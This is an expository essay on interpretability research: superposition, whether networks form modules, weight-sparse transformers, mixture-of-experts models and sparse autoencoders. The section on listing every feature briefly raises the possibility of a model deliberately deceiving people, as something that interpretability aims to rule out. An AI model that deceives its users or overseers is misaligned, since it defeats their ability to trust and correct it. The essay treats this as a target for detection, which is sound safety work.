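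This is good evidence that small networks can learn to compute in superposition, but also that they may not do so under the usual squared error. The absolute-value networks did share neurons under squared error, perhaps because they had biases and a final ReLU that could remove interference.

Modules made of neurons are unlikely in such a code, because silencing the neurons for one input would disturb up to about 54 of the other 99 inputs. Each input uses 5.5 neurons on average, and each of those neurons is also used for about 10 other inputs.

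### Does superposition hide modules?

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, suggested that superposition hides modules but doesn't remove them. Features that are far apart in the network's organization interfere least, so unrelated features are the best ones to store together. Neurons would then mix features from different modules, and would look disorganized even if the features were organized. Olah thought this was probably why branch specialization breaks down in later layers, and expected the organization to reappear if researchers could undo superposition.

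Olah calls the essay's ideas "extremely speculative" and reports no new experiment in it. The toy models support one step of the argument, that features which rarely occur together can share neurons with little added error. But such features can be related. An edge at one point in an image usually has one orientation, so detectors for very different orientations should rarely be active together there, even though they belong to the same family. The toy models suggest that these detectors would share neurons with each other, which could leave a curve module intact.

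Superposition would therefore disrupt modules mainly where related features occur together, as fur and ears do. The toy models can't show how common this is in real networks.

### Removing subspaces

Saha and colleagues ran the kind of removal experiment that the work on branches lacked. They trained 256-neuron recurrent networks, which update the same neurons at every time step, on 11 tasks from neuroscience. They compared two tasks that share no computational requirements: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They removed each task's block of coordinates at every time step and measured accuracy on both tasks.

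Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which squashes each activation to between −1 and 1. In a separate experiment, tanh networks judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. The double dissociation scores were:

| What the map may do | Tanh, opposite direction vs stronger stimulus | Softplus, same two tasks | Tanh, motion vs colour |
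|---|---|---|---|
| Select neurons | 0.00 | 0.59 | near 0 |
| Rotate the axes | 0.37 | 0.73 | near 0 |
| Apply a general linear map | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.28 |

In the softplus networks, separate sets of neurons already performed much of the computation for each task. In the tanh networks, studying neurons would have shown no modules, but a rotation revealed partly separate subspaces. The motion and colour functions separated only under a general linear map. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, about chance, and left accuracy on colour at 84%. Removing the colour block had roughly the reverse effect.

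The separation was far from complete, though. When Saha and colleagues removed the coordinates they had assigned to neither function, accuracy on both motion and colour fell to about 72%, so the two functions also rely on shared or redundant information outside their own blocks.

A flexible enough map might impose a division that the network doesn't have, even when tested on fresh trials. This is somewhat worrying here because Saha and colleagues searched for separation and saved the version of each map with the best estimated dissociation score.

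The controls make it unlikely that the search created the result. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps averaged 0.26, while random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts averaged 0.0009. Maps learned from shuffled targets averaged 0.01. Pairs of tasks that share their core computation never scored above about 0.05, even with the most favourable settings. But the results don't show that a researcher would arrive at the same division without choosing the two functions in advance.

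The evidence from vision and language models is weaker. According to the paper's abstract, removing subspaces dissociates content from style and syntax from meaning, but the methods section describes removal only for the recurrent networks. For the other models, Saha and colleagues tested retrieval by looking up an input's nearest neighbours within each block and checking what those neighbours shared with the input.

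In Swin-Base, an image model, a general linear map divided the representation into a style block and a content block. An image's neighbours in the style block were 16 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content block. When the blocks were formed by selecting neurons instead, the ratio was only 1.1. In three language models, syntax and meaning also separated much better after a linear map than by neuron. ResNets, another family of image models, showed little separation of content and style under any map.

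Retrieval shows where information is, but the network may not use that information. In the motion and colour experiment, for example, Saha and colleagues found single directions that predicted the motion and colour signals well, but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They list removal experiments in vision models as a next step.

These results also leave open whether modules survive superposition, where features outnumber dimensions. The recurrent networks show that modules can survive when individual neurons serve several functions, but Saha and colleagues didn't count features, and 256 neurons may be plenty for 11 tasks.

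### Different circuits, same function

Studying neurons can make a modular network look unmodular, and comparing circuits can lead to the opposite mistake. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) tests whether language models use different circuits to copy rare and common words. Its circuits consist of connections between large components, such as whole layers of neurons, rather than between features.

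The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". Bayat Makou and colleagues drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a mixed control. They found each circuit with an automatic method that removes a connection if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the model's output. They extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

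The circuits for different bands had different connections, and the circuits for rarer words were larger. But connections found for one band also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search within one band also produced different circuits that did the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this apparent specialization between bands "phantom specialization". A smaller study of subject-verb agreement showed the same pattern.

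Their tests can detect real specialization. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on a cue. In six of these models, removing components confirmed that copying and recall depended on different parts, and the same analysis found circuits that differed in both function and structure.

It isn't very surprising that copying a rare word works like copying a common one, so this is weak evidence against modules in general. It is a better argument against inferring modules from structure alone, and reliance on that inference is the main weakness of the evidence from branches. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't look at features inside components, so rare and common words could still depend on different features within the same one.

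## How should researchers study a model under each picture?

If modules follow neurons or branches, researchers can map a network first and study the details later. Someone interested in curves could start with the 5x5 branch of mixed3b and inspect its neurons directly. If features are in superposition, this approach fails because each neuron may mix unrelated features. Researchers then have to recover the features before working out which ones belong together.

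Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue that a system is easier to reverse-engineer the more its functions can be tied to specific parts, and that superposition will usually prevent this in today's networks. They would rather change the architecture, and even the hardware, to keep computation local. But their argument is mainly about tying concepts to neurons, and Saha and colleagues partly separated functions by subspace without recovering individual features. Their method requires choosing the functions in advance, so it doesn't help with functions nobody has thought to look for.

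### Why list every feature?

Anthropic's interest in superposition came largely from safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be able to say that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. With a complete list of features, researchers could make claims about all of them and so rule out whole types of circuit. A model that understands the world has to represent deception, so they thought it more realistic to show that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits than to show that the model has no such feature. A complete list might also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

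Without superposition, researchers could build a list of features by finding one feature's direction, removing it, and searching what remains. With superposition, even the first removal can erase other features.

A less ambitious plan is to understand the model on a narrow range of inputs, but this can look easier than it is. In the toy model with one bundle of animal features and one of building features, a researcher who tested only animal inputs would find three perpendicular features with no interference and miss the building features that point the opposite way. Elhage and colleagues argued that such local accounts are not enough, because a safety claim has to hold for all the inputs a model might receive, including kinds absent from its training data.

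### Building models without superposition

One remedy is to train models without superposition. In the toy models, a penalty on the hidden activations is enough to do this, but it also raises the loss. Bricken and colleagues tried something similar in language models by limiting how many neurons could be active at once, in the extreme case to one. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated features.

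The reason is the trade-off in the one-neuron example, where firing for two of the four features gave a lower loss (about 0.69) than firing for one (about 0.82). The same trade-off applies to every neuron in a model where only one neuron can fire at a time.

The result of this example depends on the loss, which above was cross-entropy. If we score the same predictions by squared error, the single-feature neuron has an error of 0 a quarter of the time and (2/3)² + 2 × (1/3)² = 2/3 otherwise, which averages 1/2. The two-feature neuron always has an error of 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2, so neither is better. Because language models train on cross-entropy, Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would make these models fully monosemantic, and turned to recovering features after training.

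OpenAI's researchers returned to the idea in late 2025, but mainly limited the connections between neurons rather than their activity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept about three quarters of the activations at zero, a much milder restriction. When each neuron has only a few connections, a model can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

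They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, or dense, models with the same overall loss. Removing just the few parts in a circuit severely harmed performance on its task.

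The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. Later in the model, an attention head (a component that copies information between positions in the text) uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the prediction.

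Another circuit tracks nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, and they also caused it in dense models of similar ability. The researchers predicted this failure before they had seen it, which is good evidence that they understood the circuit.

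The result is weaker evidence for modules, because a small circuit need not be separate from the rest of the model. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only 9. Gao and colleagues also found that some of the circuit's parts responded to other things in ordinary code, and that concepts in more complex tasks were still spread over several shared parts. This fits the prediction that architecture alone won't remove polysemantic neurons, although it can make them much less of a problem. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted one at a time, unlike the weights of dense models.

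The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, the dense model's prediction changed too. These results are preliminary, but if the method works at a larger scale, sparse models could help explain dense ones without replacing them.

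Mixture-of-experts models may offer an easier way to reduce superposition. In these models, a layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of them. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that such models would have less superposition. Superposition lets features share neurons that would otherwise be idle most of the time, such as neurons for German when the text is French. A mixture-of-experts model can keep separate neurons for German and not run them on French text, so sharing them has less benefit.

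The prediction holds in toy models. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) gave 100 features to models with 20 dimensions in total. The dense model stored the most features per dimension, and dividing the same dimensions among more experts brought that ratio down towards one. However, the dense model also had the lowest loss. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

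Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, tested 12 real language models. They checked how well a classifier could detect each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of computer code, from the activation of a single neuron. Classifiers did consistently better with single neurons from experts than with single neurons from dense models. The advantage was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts for each token.

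Two aspects of the test favour the experts. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. They also used the best result from any expert in any layer, and a model with many experts may have more neurons to choose from. A neuron that detects one concept well may also respond to others. The results fit the prediction, but Herbst and colleagues didn't count features, so the results don't show how much superposition is left.

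### Recovering features after training

The other main remedy is to accept superposition and look for the features in a model that has already been trained. A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. Let x be the list of a layer's activations. The autoencoder first computes a strength for each of its features,

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + c),

where the matrix Wₑ and the biases b and c are learned. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

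x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Each direction dᵢ has length 1. Training minimizes

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, and λ sets how heavily.

The second term matters because the same activations can be written in many ways when there are more directions than dimensions. For example, the three directions 120 degrees apart sum to zero, so feature 2 at strength 1 gives exactly the same activations as feature 2 at strength 2 together with features 1 and 3 at strength 1 each. The total strength is 1 in the first description and 4 in the second, so training favours the first.

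Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons and studied a set of 4,096 learned features in detail. One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training text, but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No neuron matches this feature, and the one with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model was using it.

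To see whether this was typical, Adam Jermyn scored a sample of features and neurons on how well he could explain them, without being told which were which. He rated weak as well as strong activations, because many neurons seem to have a single meaning when judged only by their strongest activations. The median score was 0 for neurons, which meant he couldn't form a hypothesis, and 12 for intervals of feature activation. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Jermyn was one of the paper's authors and may sometimes have been able to guess which items were features, since they tend to be active much less often. But features also did better in automated tests. When the language model Claude used a written explanation to judge which tokens a feature or neuron would make more likely, it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for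 random guessing.

The researchers also replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which preserved 79% of the reduction in loss that the layer provides. An autoencoder with 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. But if the layer has many rare features that each contribute very little, the missing 5.5% could include most of its features. This is a serious problem for safety claims, because a dangerous behaviour might depend on a feature that is hardly ever active.

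The method works on much larger models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. However, about 65% of the features never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the researchers called their set of features incomplete.

### Are the recovered features real?

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several problems with sparse autoencoders. Some features never activate, some are duplicates, and some change when training starts from different random weights. The list also includes absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate where a more specific one does, and splitting, in which one feature breaks into several.

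Bricken and colleagues had already seen splitting. Their autoencoder with 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. They argue that this makes it less important to choose the right number of features, since a small set can summarize a larger one. That seems fair if the aim is to understand roughly what a model does, but less so if the aim is to list every feature, because the list keeps changing with the size of the autoencoder.

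Shi and colleagues highlight a more basic worry, that an autoencoder can score well without having found the model's features. The evidence comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which first tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, in 100 dimensions. Three of the four kinds accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The best kind recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

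Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models, requiring the autoencoders' directions to stay close to their random starting points. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on how well a language model could describe their features, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On a test of editing facts, such as changing the country that a model associates with Paris without changing the language, they scored 0.73 and ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72.

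These autoencoders could still have learned a good deal about the model, even though their directions stayed "close to random". Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that started at right angles to a real feature could therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. That is high in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly perpendicular.

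When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the autoencoders accounted for 58% of the variation, compared with 85% for ordinary ones, and scored around 0.6 on editing. But they still sometimes matched ordinary autoencoders when tested on detecting a concept, such as sentiment, with a single feature. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

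*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a similar problem. In many settings, autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights got scores similar to those for trained models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had run a version of this control by shuffling their model's weights. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. Single-token features are easy to describe, which might be why automated scores can be high for a model with random weights.

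Korznikov and colleagues say that they are criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not rejecting the method. This seems right. The evidence for the Arabic feature doesn't depend on an average score. Researchers checked what activates the feature and what happens when they remove it, and they found a similar feature in a second model trained from different random weights. But researchers have checked only a small number of features this closely, and the standard scores aren't reliable evidence for the rest.

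### Grouping the recovered features

Even a reliable list of millions of features would be hard to use without some larger structure. In Anthropic's circuit-tracing work of 2025, researchers drew graphs of how features affect each other as a model responds to a prompt. To make the graphs readable, they merged features with related meanings, such as several to do with Texas, into groups called supernodes. They chose the groups by hand, so we can't conclude from them that the model itself is organized this way. Gao and colleagues also point out that the connections between features are clean only when researchers analyse one prompt at a time. The graphs are therefore local accounts of the kind that Elhage and colleagues thought insufficient.

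Bricken and colleagues relied more on an algorithm, UMAP, which draws points from a high-dimensional space on a flat map while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. They applied it to the feature directions from three autoencoders of different sizes. Features for base64 formed one cluster and features for Arabic script another. UMAP positioned the features, but the researchers picked out the clusters by eye and named them.

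These clusters don't fit the main pattern in the toy models, where features that occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room. Bricken and colleagues suggest that real features are often close together because they have similar effects. For example, features for full stops in different contexts should all make the model predict a space and a capital letter. If so, a family of related features might occupy a small part of activation space, which would make it easier to separate from other families. But splitting could also produce these clusters. If an autoencoder breaks one feature into ten similar pieces, the pieces will form a cluster even if the model has no family of features there.

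Mixture-of-experts models allow a more direct test because their groups are built into the architecture. Experts are branches, since they run in parallel until the model adds up their outputs. If branch specialization carries over to language models, related features should be found in the same expert.

Herbst and colleagues think experts do have coherent jobs. They had a language model write a one-sentence description of each expert in several layers of three models. For most experts, a second language model could use the description to tell fairly accurately which texts activated the expert. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completes chemical names.

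Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reached a different conclusion using sparse autoencoders. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then used k-means clustering to sort written descriptions of the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If each expert handled one subject, its 20 features should all fall into one group. If the features were assigned at random to groups of equal size, they would fall into about 50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6 groups. The averages were 11.3 in one model and 10.8 in another, so experts are somewhat more coherent than chance but far from having a single subject.

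The two results may be compatible. An expert that closes brackets could do so in texts about many subjects, and an algorithm that sorts descriptions by meaning might count this one job as several. A short description could also capture an expert's most obvious job and miss the others, particularly since Herbst and colleagues based each description on the 20 texts where the expert had its strongest effect.

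Lasy and colleagues think that unrelated features share experts, as they share neurons, because they rarely interfere with each other. They also point to a cause specific to these models, which are usually trained with a penalty for using some experts much more than others. If a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, this penalty pushes the router to spread each subject over many experts. AlexNet and InceptionV1 had neither a router nor this penalty, so their branches could specialize without this pressure.
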